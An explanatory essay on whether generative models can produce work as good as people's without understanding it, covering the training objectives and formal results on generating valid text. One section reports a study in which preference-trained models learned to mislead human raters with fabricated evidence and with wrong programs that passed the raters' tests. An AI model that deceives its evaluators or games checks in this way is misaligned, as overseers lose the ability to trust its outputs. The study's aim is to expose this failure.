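# Whether generative models can match human work without understanding it

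## The question, and what generation and understanding mean here

Generative models are computer programs that produce text, images, code and other material on request. Developers train them with an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the program's output resembles a very large collection of examples, most of them made by people. Readers and viewers now often rate the results at least as highly as skilled human work. People usually have to understand a kind of work before they can produce it well, but researchers disagree about whether the same is true of generative models.

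A small case illustrates the disagreement. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a story that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, wrote about three friends who build a house. The story was good and mentioned years of "sketching designs", but when questioned about it, GPT-4 answered that the friends had sketched only one design. A person able to write that story would be unlikely to make that mistake. The paper also describes an image generator that drew a correct picture to order, which a second model could not pick out from among plausible alternatives. This is a weaker illustration because the model that failed to recognize the picture was not the one that drew it.

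### The generative AI paradox

From cases like these, West and colleagues drew a hypothesis they call the generative AI paradox, that models seem to acquire the ability to generate more readily than the ability to understand. For people, generating is usually harder; far more people can follow a detective novel than can write one. The paper opens with the physicist Richard Feynman's remark "What I cannot create, I do not understand", and its subtitle reverses it: "What It Can Create, It May Not Understand". The two are compatible, because Feynman's remark makes the ability to create necessary for understanding, and the hypothesis is only that it is not sufficient. But the hypothesis does cast doubt on the everyday assumption that whoever wrote a good essay knows the subject.

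The formal version is short:

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

Here t is a task, such as summarising news articles, g is a score for generation on that task, and u is a score for understanding on the same task. The arrow means "implies". The margin ε (epsilon) keeps trivial differences from counting; West and colleagues want it to be "reasonably large" but don't specify a number. The formula means that a person who generates as well as the model does at task t will understand better than the model by more than ε.

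Suppose, for example, that a person and a model both write acceptable summaries 80% of the time, but on questions that test understanding of summaries, the person scores 95% and the model 75%. The 20-point gap exceeds an ε of 10 points, so the hypothesis holds for summarising. If the model scored 88% instead, the gap would be 7 points and the hypothesis would fail.

The formula always compares the model with a person, not the model's two scores with each other. If a model scored 80% on generation and 82% on understanding, the hypothesis would still hold, because the person, at 95%, would be 13 points ahead on understanding. The formula also expresses less than the verbal hypothesis. West and colleagues propose that a model's ability to generate is "not contingent upon" its ability to understand, which is a claim about dependence, while the inequality records only a gap between scores. A model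 could satisfy it and still use whatever understanding it has to write every sentence.

Applying the formula takes some assumptions too, because it is hard to find a person who exactly matches the model. When people did worse than the model at generation but better at understanding, West and colleagues counted the result in favour of the hypothesis, reasoning that people who generated better would understand at least as well as these people did. They also assumed, without testing anyone, that people would answer questions about their own work almost perfectly, which is plausible for simple questions about a story they have just written.

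### Generation and two ways to test understanding

West and colleagues define generation as producing observable content that satisfies a request. Human raters or automatic checks can score this content for correctness, for style, or by asking which of two outputs people prefer. The same output can score well on one measure and poorly on another, as when an elegant summary contains a wrong date.

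Researchers can't score understanding directly, so they test for its effects. In a selective test, the model must pick the right answer from a set of candidates, as in a multiple-choice exam. In an interrogative test, the model answers questions about model-generated output, which West and colleagues compare to an oral exam. For example, if the task is to continue a conversation, writing the next line is generation. Choosing the fitting line from four options is a selective test, and answering questions afterwards about what a speaker wanted, or whether the line was appropriate, is an interrogative test.

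Understanding (or comprehension) in this operational sense is the measured ability to select, explain, question or apply a kind of output correctly. The definition is deliberately narrow so that researchers can test people and models on the same items, but a system may pass without understanding the items in the ordinary sense. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe how BERT, an early language model, scored close to humans on a test of reasoning about arguments. One item argued that felons should be allowed to vote, used a car thief as the example, and offered two statements, that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. The researchers who reported BERT's score also found that the presence of words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the items to remove that clue, BERT did little better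 than chance.

Failures can also mislead. Language models often failed a puzzle about what a person believes is inside a mislabelled bag when the experimenter made the bag transparent, and some readers concluded that the models could not track beliefs at all. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, cite later work in which spelling out what a person can see through a transparent bag resolved many of the errors on such puzzles, so at least those errors came from missing that fact rather than from an inability to track beliefs.

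### Three senses of understanding

The dispute is partly about what "understanding" means. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell and Krakauer report, 51% of 480 language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed.

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) distinguish several things people may mean by "understanding". On an ability-based account, understanding depends on what a system can do, while on a model-based account it depends on which representations the system holds and which procedures it runs. Some people also require that the system experience something, however skilled or well organised it is.

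An example from Chen and colleagues shows how the first two accounts can disagree. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of measured distances. EQUATION uses Newton's physics and computes the distance as half of g times the time squared, where g here is the acceleration due to gravity. On one test, EQUATION gets 76% of the answers right because its formula ignores air resistance, while LOOK-UP gets 83%. Anyone who equates understanding with the score must prefer LOOK-UP, but someone who treats the score as indirect evidence of something inside the program can prefer EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time. An ability-based account can also favour EQUATION if the test includes cases outside the table. For example, if the table covers only whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives about 31 metres.

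Both accounts have problems. Any test covers a finite number of cases, but an ability is supposed to extend beyond them. And inner structure may go unused. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it, and few would say that person understands the law.

People have the experiential sense in mind when they observe that a language model has no body. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of a tickle, which people know as a sensation and a model can know only as a word among other words. Lin (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. He grants current models substantial functional understanding in bounded domains, meaning that they use information appropriately across tasks, but denies them the embodied, experiential kind. That denial is hard to check because, as Chen and colleagues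 note, there is no widely accepted account of subjective experience or way to measure it. The evidence on generative models therefore bears on the first two senses, with test scores measuring what the models can do and studies of their internal workings examining how they are organised.

### How the models are trained and used

A language model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text such as words or pieces of words. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". In the first stage, pretraining, the model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that did come next and adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make that token more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Anthropic,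 which makes the Claude models, describes the aim of this stage as getting the model to "understand the fundamentals of language", evidently in the ability-based sense. Developers then train the same weights further on examples of instructions with good responses and on human judgements of which outputs are better. They also train so-called reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before answering. After that the weights stay fixed. To answer a request, the model computes probabilities for the next token, a sampling rule picks one, the system adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Products often wrap the model in other software, which can greatly affect test scores. Lin cites a system with access to genetics databases that scored 0.83 on a genomics test, where language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

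Most image generators are diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes a common form of the training, in which real images are blended with random noise, in proportions from a faint speckle to pure static, and a neural network learns to estimate the direction of the clean image. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure static and moves in small steps, removing a little noise at each. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) explains that at every step the network points towards the average of all the clean images that would fit both the noisy picture so far and the user's prompt. Text can enter the training late. In *LLaDA-Image* (2026), the network was trained on images alone until it had a basic ability to generate, and only then were images with captions introduced.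 Models are often trained further on human preferences, and *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reviews the methods for this.

### The three parts of the question

Neither procedure includes understanding as an explicit goal. The part of the question that concerns the training objective is whether such training can still produce high-quality output without understanding, and West and colleagues suspect that it can. The objective rewards output that resembles the training data, and it encourages understanding only where understanding helps with that. A language model also learns from a great many authors, so its output may drift towards what is typical of their texts at the expense of details that a single careful author would keep straight, such as how many designs the friends sketched.

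Beckmann and Queloz (2025) reply in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that we can infer little from the objective about how a model meets it. A model that must continue texts about the Golden Gate Bridge, across many descriptions and languages, will predict better if it links them all to one internal representation. Keller and Eisenmann draw a comparison with evolution, which produced territories and social bonds from objectives as simple as staying alive and reproducing. These replies establish that understanding could develop from prediction, which West and colleagues already accept. The remaining disagreement is over how often understanding is the most efficient way to predict well, and for which kinds of work.

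West and colleagues hold that in people, basic understanding nearly always comes before expert-level output. They suggest that models might differ partly because of how much text they are trained on. An average reader would need more than 32 years to read Wikipedia, and training data that contains far more than that may already include a solution that a person would have to work out. The contrast depends on whether people really do understand before they produce good work, which is itself an empirical question.

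The remaining question is whether we can infer intelligence from output. When a law graduate does well in the bar exam, examiners take the score as a sign of much that the exam did not test. GPT-4 has scored in the top 10% on the same exam, and Chen and colleagues ask whether the score means the same for a system that has no legal experience and perhaps lacks the ability to generalise that the exam is supposed to assess. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, think this kind of inference is risky for language models. A person who can explain a thing can usually also predict it, diagnose its faults and control it, so one ability is fair evidence of the others. In a language model, they argue, many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output, so a good answer may come from shallow mechanisms, and a model may give a bad answer despite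 having a sound procedure because other mechanisms outweighed it. They accept that human brains also do many things at once, but reply that in people the relevant abilities still occur together reliably enough for the inference to work in practice.

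## What training rewards: matching a distribution and pleasing raters

Pretraining scores a language model only by cross-entropy, which penalises it on every token according to how little probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Developers then add rewards for outputs that raters prefer or that pass an automatic check. Each of these scoring rules penalises some mistakes more heavily than others. If models can produce good work without understanding it, the mistakes they keep making should be among those penalised lightly.

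### What cross-entropy measures

The penalty on one token is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next and ln is the natural logarithm. The penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, ln 2 (about 0.69) for 0.5, and about 4.6 for 0.01, measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026) derives this rule from the aim of making the training text as probable as possible under the model. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, and taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum of penalties. The training procedure averages this sum over a batch of texts and adjusts the model's weights to lower the average.

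Even a perfect model pays some penalty, because most sentences can continue in several ways. Let p stand for the probabilities with which the training text continues from a given point, and q for the model's probabilities at the same point. The average penalty is

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

where the sum covers every possible next token x. Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) ln p(x) splits it into two parts:

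H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The entropy, H(p), equals −Σ p(x) ln p(x). It measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no model can lower it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q), equals Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)) and measures how far the model's probabilities are from the text's. It is zero when the two match exactly and positive otherwise. Training can therefore reduce only the divergence, which makes pretraining a form of distribution matching.

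Suppose "The cat slept on the" continues with "sofa" 80% of the time and "mat" 20% of the time, and a model assigns them probabilities of 60% and 40%. The model's average penalty is 0.59 nats, of which 0.50 is entropy and 0.09 is divergence. If it assigned 80% and 20%, its average penalty would be only the 0.50 nats of entropy.

The formula rewards truth and good sense only to the extent that they show up in the text. Williamson suggests thinking of a pretrained model, before any further training, as a slightly lossy compression of the internet that will produce lies or gibberish about as often as the internet does. *TruthfulQA* (2021), an early test of whether models repeat common human falsehoods, found that the largest models in the GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J families did worse than smaller ones. It attributed many of the errors to the models having learned to imitate false statements. Matching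 the training text more closely can therefore lead to more false answers.

Cross-entropy also rewards well-judged uncertainty, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse models that answer yes-or-no questions with a fixed level of confidence. By their formula, a model that is right 90% of the time but always 99% confident has an average loss of 0.47 nats per question, while one that is right 85% of the time and always 85% confident has a loss of 0.42. The less accurate model scores better because its lower confidence reduces the penalty for its mistakes.

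As developers add weights and data, the loss falls along a predictable curve, known as a scaling law. Williamson gives the usual form:

L(N, D) = L∞ + AN^(−α) + BD^(−β)

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of data, L∞ is the entropy of the text, and researchers fit the other constants to experiments. The formula predicts how much divergence will remain in a model of a given size, but not which tokens it will remain on.

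### How a tiny penalty can hide a serious error

Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on comprehension. Two words fit the surrounding phrase equally well there, but anyone who has followed the text knows which one comes next, as when a story has to mention how many designs its characters drew. Suppose also that a model matches the training text perfectly on the other 999 tokens and gives each of the two words a probability of 0.5. Its loss on that one token is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, which adds about 0.0007 nats per token to the average over all 1,000. If its total loss were 2 nats per token, full comprehension would lower the loss by 0.035%.

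The effect on a finished text is much larger. A 5,000-token story contains five such tokens, and the model's chance of getting all five right is (1/2)^5, or 1 in 32. Training averages the penalties, but the chance of getting the whole story right is the product of the probabilities. The divergence over the whole story is 5 ln 2, or about 3.5 nats.

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between the loss per token, which is modest in current language models, and the loss per sequence, which generally grows with length. When they trained models on a graph reasoning task, the divergence per sequence grew in proportion to problem length. They also found that further training could lower the divergence while making good answers harder to get from repeated attempts.

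Readers of the story can't see that the model was uncertain. The sampling rule picks one of the two words, and a word with a 50% probability looks the same on the page as one with a 100% probability.

The text that follows may even hide the mistake. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, separate a token's role as a prediction target from its role as context for later tokens. They corrupted training text in a controlled way and found that making a wrong token easier to predict reduced the harm it did as a target but increased the harm it did as context. They also point out that a model picks each token to fit the text so far, then continues with text that fits the token, so the choice is never checked against independent text. If a model writes that the friends drew one design, the next paragraph will probably suit a single design and read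 smoothly.

An image generator's training penalises the squared error of its estimate, averaged over the picture. In a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, an extra finger 20 pixels wide and 80 long covers 0.15% of the area. If the finger differs from the correct background by half the brightness scale, it adds the same penalty as making the whole picture about 2% too bright. Almost all viewers would notice a sixth finger, but few would notice the change in brightness. This calculation is simplified, since many generators work on a compressed version of the image, but the average still gives little weight to a small region that matters a great deal to viewers.

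Researchers knew before current models existed that these averages can be a poor guide to quality. Veličković and colleagues cite work from 2015 in which image models with good likelihood scores produced poor samples, and models with poor scores produced good ones. They also prove a result about language models that copy strings of zeros and ones. Suppose a model can copy an arbitrarily long string of zeros with complete confidence. As the string gets longer, changing only its last digit to a one has less and less effect on the model's output. Beyond some length, the model copies the changed string as all zeros and gets the last digit wrong. But it predicts every other digit almost perfectly, so its average loss on the changed string approaches zero as the length grows. The training signal from that string also vanishes, so training can't correct the error.

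The proof applies to the standard type of network with the position-encoding methods in common use. Veličković and colleagues checked it on a small model trained only to copy and on Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model, where the results were noisier but followed the same trend. The case is extreme, because a single digit among thousands rarely matters in ordinary text.

The figure of one token in 1,000 is also only an assumption. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) uses a measure called LongPPL that comes fairly close to isolating those tokens. A reference model predicts each token twice, once from the full text and once from a nearby chunk. LongPPL keeps the tokens that are clearly easier to predict with the full text, leaving out any that are still hard. These tokens depend on distant text, but not all of them require comprehension, since a name that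 appeared ten pages earlier may only need to be copied.

### The argument that good prediction requires understanding

The same formula also supports the opposite conclusion. If the divergence were exactly zero, the model's probabilities would equal the text's in every context the text includes, such as a story followed by a question about it. The model would then answer with the right number of designs about as often as the people who write such answers do, and it would make their mistakes at the same rate. By the ability-based account, such a model understands stories as well as those writers do, whatever goes on inside it.

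The argument has some force even without a perfect match. At each point in the text, training adjusts the model's score for a candidate token in proportion to p − q, the difference between the text's probability and the model's. These adjustments cancel out on average for the 999 tokens that the model already predicts as well as possible, but they all push in the same direction for the remaining token. Once a model has learned the style of its training text, it can improve only on the tokens that depend on comprehension, even if each improvement is tiny.

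Small models seem to learn form before meaning. Williamson reproduces samples from a small model trained on Shakespeare. After 200 steps its output looked random, and after 1,000 it contained mostly English words and a speaker's name in capitals. After 2,400 steps it produced passable imitations such as "That everlature by Romeo: what news", which sounds like a line of verse but has no meaning.

Simple counting can't take a model much further. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon generated text by opening a book at random, reading until he found the current word and copying down the word after it. One result began "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". Using more context would give better text, but most longer phrases have never occurred before. Williamson notes that Google found no instance of even the three-word phrase "tickled an echidna". A model that predicts new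 sentences well must therefore have learned something more general than a table of phrases.

Williamson gives an example in which predicting the next token seems to require understanding. A proof in a graduate geometry textbook breaks off just before a symbol. A mathematician can tell from the style of the passage that the symbol must stand for a point, but can't tell which point even from the whole paragraph. A reader who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be almost certain which point it is. Williamson concludes that a system that is very good at predicting the next token "necessarily has some sort of understanding".

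Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the best-known statement of this view. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that predicting the next token well requires understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". People's thoughts and feelings produce what they write, so in his view a model that predicts the writing well enough must have learned something about them. In a conversation with the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he described text as "a projection of the world". He also thought prediction could take models beyond the people they learn from, because a good enough model could extrapolate how a person of exceptional insight would write, even if no such person exists.

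*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) retells an example about a detective story. To predict the culprit, a model has to follow the particular facts, lies and motives in the book, and can't rely on butlers often being guilty. The example is good, but a culprit's name is the kind of rare token that barely affects the average loss.

Queloz and Beckmann argue that understanding and prediction are closely linked but not the same. They describe the link in terms of compression. Storing data using a model takes a description of length L(M) + L(D|M), where L(M) is the length of the model's own description and L(D|M) is the length of what the model fails to predict. For a language model, the second term is the sum of the penalties over the text. When Johannes Kepler reduced Tycho Brahe's two decades of planetary observations to three laws, he shortened the record because he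 had found how the planets move. A stenographer could also have shortened it by rewriting it in shorthand, without learning anything about planets. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that understanding makes compression possible, but that compression alone doesn't prove understanding. They add that a learner can lower L(D|M) on past data by exploiting superficial correlations that fail on new data.

This reply conflicts with Sutskever's view less than it may seem to. Queloz and Beckmann define understanding as having a mental model that is sensitive to the structure of a domain and helps to predict it. They credit many deep-learning systems with what they call opaque understanding, meaning that the systems predict very well using models too complicated for anyone to inspect or teach. People need to show each other what they know and pass it on, which favours short, clear principles, but training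 for prediction alone creates no such pressure. However, Queloz and Beckmann also expect an agent that understands to make errors that follow a pattern, and a model that gets a story's details right in one sample and wrong in the next would fail that test.

Another objection is that good prediction can come from an unusually good memory. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) warns that when psychologists use language models to study human reading, the models' probabilities may depend on short-term and long-term memory far beyond a person's. A model may have stored something close enough to the answer that it doesn't have to work out the next word, as a person would.

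In a second interview with Patel, in November 2025, Sutskever said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He argued that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that models make. This is consistent with his earlier claim, which was about models that predict well enough. But it suggests that a model can predict text very well by ordinary standards without predicting well enough for his claim to apply.

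### Why generation might outrun understanding

*The Generative AI Paradox* offers several hypotheses, for others to test, about why there is a gap between generation and understanding. One is that language models learn a medium rather than an author. West and colleagues suggest that the output therefore tends to be "distributionally correct" rather than "individually correct". For example, the work might take two years in half of a set of stories about friends building a house, and three years in the other half. A model that writes "two" and "three" equally often has the right distribution. But a story that begins with two years and ends with three is wrong, even though both numbers are common in such stories.

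Cross-entropy penalises the contradiction, because the model predicts each word from all the text before it, and human stories that mention two years at the start seldom mention three at the end. A model that matched the distribution perfectly would therefore also get individual stories right, or at least be as consistent as human authors. The explanation works only for models that match imperfectly, and it relies on a guess that they fall short on details that few tokens depend on.

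Lin criticises the related idea that language models produce the average of the internet. A user sees one sample, and changing the prompt or the sampling settings changes the result, so bland, averaged text is partly a product decision. West and colleagues accept that context can bring a model closer to imitating a particular person.

In practice, prompting doesn't bring a model very close to an individual author's style. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) asked several models to write reviews in the style of specific people. Each model kept a recognisable style that differed from the human authors' and from the other models'. Some reused the authors' sentences almost word for word, which the paper counts as copying rather than style transfer. Most of the others followed an instruction not to copy, and repeated fewer phrases than human reviewers typically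 share with one another. The differences between the models count against the idea that they simply reproduce a shared medium, and may come from the training that follows pretraining. Developers can also train a model further on an author's books, which changes its weights and not just its context.

West and colleagues' point about how much text models are trained on fits both the warning about superhuman memory and Sutskever's comparison with a teenager. If the amount of training text explains the gap between generation and understanding, the gap should be widest on familiar kinds of work, and generation should also be worse on unfamiliar kinds.

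Finally, they suggest that developers may have favoured architectures and training methods that are good at generation, because generation is harder for people than understanding and therefore more valuable in a machine. As a parallel, they note that popular language-model architectures suit languages like English, which receive the most research attention. Economic pressure could explain why developers chose these methods, but not how a model can write a good story and then fail a question about it. The pressure can also favour understanding. Sutskever told Patel that developers often design training tasks with published tests in mind, so that a new model will score well at release. Many of those tests ask models to select or explain answers.

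### Imitating a better model

Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The training still uses cross-entropy, but the text comes from a single source, so it is easier to see what the weaker model picks up. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on public conversations with ChatGPT. About 70 crowd workers then compared answers to 255 new prompts without knowing which model had written them, and rated about 70% of the best imitator's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

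The imitators had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also did so 13% of the time and the imitator 81%. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the model with 13 billion weights fell from 20 points to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. In one example, the imitator explained a machine-learning method in the same format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the explanation was completely wrong.

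These results are consistent with training that minimizes average loss, because every conversation in the training data is an example of ChatGPT's style, while any particular fact appears in only a few. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same model on 6,000 ChatGPT-written question-and-answer pairs that resembled the test, its score rose to 27. So imitation can also transfer content if the training data cover it. The researchers attribute the failure of the broader training partly to the weaker models' limited knowledge, since larger base models improved steadily on the factual tests.

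The study also shows that a general impression of quality can be unreliable. Workers who lacked expertise or time often missed factual errors in confident, well-organised answers. The researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge and found the same trends.

### Training on what raters prefer

Preference training, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback, replaces resemblance with approval. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and people indicate which they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. In a common version, the difference between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer one answer to the other:

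P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the score, and if A scores one point higher than the other answer, raters should prefer A about 73% of the time. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

Training on raters' preferences can amplify small biases. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. A reward model that learns this accurately will score the wrong answer about 0.4 points higher. A model trained to match the distribution of preferences would give the wrong answer 60% of the time, but one trained to maximise its score should give it every time, unless developers limit how much training can change the model.

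Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary preference training has this effect on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time would accept it, and how the training procedure scores it. Developers want correct answers but usually optimise the training score, which is an easily computed approximation of whether a person would accept the answer.

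In one of their tasks, a model with 7 billion weights answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Its reward came from a model of human judgements, either of arguments like these or of chatbot answers in general. In the other task, a different model of the same size wrote programs and earned a reward if a program passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated the raters, who typically checked programs with a few easy tests of their own. The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

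After the models were trained, raters accepted more of their outputs, but the share of correct outputs barely rose. Acceptance rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading task, depending on the reward, and by 14.3 points on programming. Raters also got worse at spotting errors, as the table shows.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
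| Reading, reward from judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had become better at making wrong answers look right. On the reading task, they invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for the wrong choice. One answer cited made-up statistics, which the rater said were persuasive. Before training, the models' incorrect programs usually failed the first test a rater wrote. Afterwards, some incorrect programs passed every test the rater tried, and the code was harder to read. The raters spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they weren't being careless.

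Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Those models were correct more often, and when wrong, they misled raters far less often. This suggests that the problem was the approximate reward, not reinforcement learning itself. The models were small by current standards, and raters with more time or expertise might have done better. Still, the result limits what a high human rating can establish about a model trained on human ratings, at least where raters can't easily check the answer.

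### Rewards for correct answers

A verifiable reward is one that the model gets only when an automatic check finds its output correct. The check might compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run a program against tests. In the usual procedure, as Sutskever described it to Patel, the model attempts a problem, sometimes with thousands of intermediate steps, and the system grades the result. Training then uses that grade as the signal for every step. No one needs to have written a similar solution before, and a wrong answer gets no reward even if it is elegant.

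This changes how much the tokens that depend on comprehension matter. In the 5,000-token story, a mistake on one of the five decisive tokens barely changes the average loss. If an automatic check could verify the whole story, a model that made the same mistake would get no reward. A model that guessed on all five would be rewarded once in 32 attempts, and training would reinforce the choices that led to the reward.

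Such training can work only if the model sometimes succeeds. Chen, Huang and colleagues call this condition coverage and study how often a good answer is at least N times less probable under the model than in the training data, because the model is unlikely to produce such an answer in N attempts. In the story example the factor is 32. The model has a 64% chance of writing at least one fully correct story in 32 attempts, and a 96% chance in 100. If the story had 50 decisive tokens, the model would succeed about once in a quadrillion attempts, so in practice there would never be a success to reinforce.

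Their main result is more encouraging for pretraining. They prove, under certain assumptions, that next-token prediction can achieve good coverage faster than it achieves a low loss per sequence, and without the same dependence on sequence length. So a pretrained model can be unreliable on any single attempt and still produce the right answer often enough for a checker to find it. The proof applies directly to picking the best of several attempts. They describe coverage as probably necessary for reinforcement learning, though its role there is less well understood.

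West and colleagues' hypothesis rests on the premise that developers train generative models directly to reproduce expert-like output. That premise no longer fully describes training for mathematics and programming. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) describes reinforcement learning after pretraining as central to improving how language models reason. Sutskever, relying on what he had seen people write online, told Patel in 2025 that developers now used more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. But no automatic check can fully establish that a story is good or that a summary has the right emphasis, so the premise, together with preference training, still describes how developers train models for much of the work that people judge by reading or looking at it.

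Automatic checks reward only what they test. The programming reward in Wen and colleagues' experiment was an automatic check, and the model learned to pass two simple tests without writing more correct programs. A check on a final answer can also reward a lucky guess or faulty reasoning that reaches the right number. Because every step receives the same grade, a useless step in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the decisive one. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* found that tokens contribute differently to learning. A random 20% was enough to estimate the training signal, but selections of particular kinds of token were not interchangeable. Beckmann and Queloz's point about next-token prediction also applies here, since a reward for correct answers doesn't determine how the model finds them.

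It is also unclear how far the resulting skills extend. Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever thought that current models were like the first student, only more so. He had seen a model introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. He had no firm explanation, but suggested that reinforcement learning might make models too narrowly focused, or that developers might have chosen training tasks too close to the published tests.

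## What is proved about generating valid text without knowing its rules

None of these training methods requires a model to state the rules of the text it produces. Whether a system could reliably produce correct text without working out those rules is partly a mathematical question, and computer scientists have answered it for a simplified kind of language. In their models, a language is a set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English or all the programs that compile.

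### Naming a language from examples

Mark Gold introduced the classic setting in 1967, and Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 exactly when a learner can succeed in it. An adversary secretly picks a language, K, from a numbered and possibly infinite list of candidates. It then shows the learner K's strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string in K eventually appears. After each string, the learner names a language from the list. It identifies K "in the limit" if all its guesses are right from some point on. The learner never sees a string labelled as invalid, and nobody tells it whether its guesses are correct.

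Suppose that integers stand in for strings, and that the list contains the set of all integers and, for every whole number n ≥ 0, the set of all integers from −n upward. One learner might guess that the language starts at 0 until it sees a negative number, and after that at the smallest number it has seen. If K starts at −3, then −3 will eventually appear, and every later guess will be right. But if K is all the integers, this learner will never be right. A learner that always guesses "all integers" will be right in that case, but wrong for every other language on the list.

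A cleverer learner would also fail. The adversary can show 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upward". It then shows −1 and continues upward from where it left off until the learner guesses "from −1 upward", then shows −2, and so on. If the learner ever fails to make the expected guess, the adversary keeps counting upward forever, and the learner fails on that language. If the learner always makes the expected guess, the adversary ends up showing every integer, so the language is all the integers and the learner has guessed wrong infinitely many times. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives this argument for a similar list made of arithmetic progressions.

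Angluin's condition for success is that every language on the list has a "tell-tale", a finite set of its strings that is not contained in any smaller language on the list that lies inside it. The set of all integers has no tell-tale here, because any finite set of integers is also contained in a language that starts at or below its smallest member. Most interesting infinite lists fail the condition, including the list of regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite number of states can recognise. According to Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), people have often taken these results as support for the view that children could not learn a language from examples without some inborn structure. Their paper, *Language Generation in the Limit*, has the same main title as Kleinberg and Mullainathan's.

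### Producing new strings instead

Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed only what the learner has to produce. After each example, the learner outputs a string, and it succeeds if, from some point on, every output is a string of K that the adversary has not yet shown. In the integer example, the learner can output the largest number seen so far, plus one. Every language on the list contains all the integers above any of its members, so this output is valid from the first example onward, even though no learner can settle which language is K.

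They prove that a learner can do this for every countable list of infinite languages. A list is countable if its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all possible grammars of a given type can be. The result holds for examples in any order, with no assumption about how probable they are.

The proof uses what Kleinberg and Mullainathan call critical languages. A language is critical if it fits all the examples so far and is contained in every earlier language on the list that also fits them. The learner can't simply output strings from the first language that fits, because that language may be too large. If "all integers" comes first, no example will ever rule it out, and the learner may output −50 when K starts at −3.

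K eventually becomes critical and stays critical. Only finitely many languages come before it on the list. Any of them that doesn't contain all of K lacks some string of K, and it stops fitting the examples once the adversary shows that string. After enough examples, every earlier language that still fits contains K. Each critical language is also a subset of the critical languages before it. At step t, the learner considers the first t languages, takes the last critical one, and outputs an unseen string from it. Once K is critical and among those t languages, the learner's choice is either K or a subset of K, so its output is valid.

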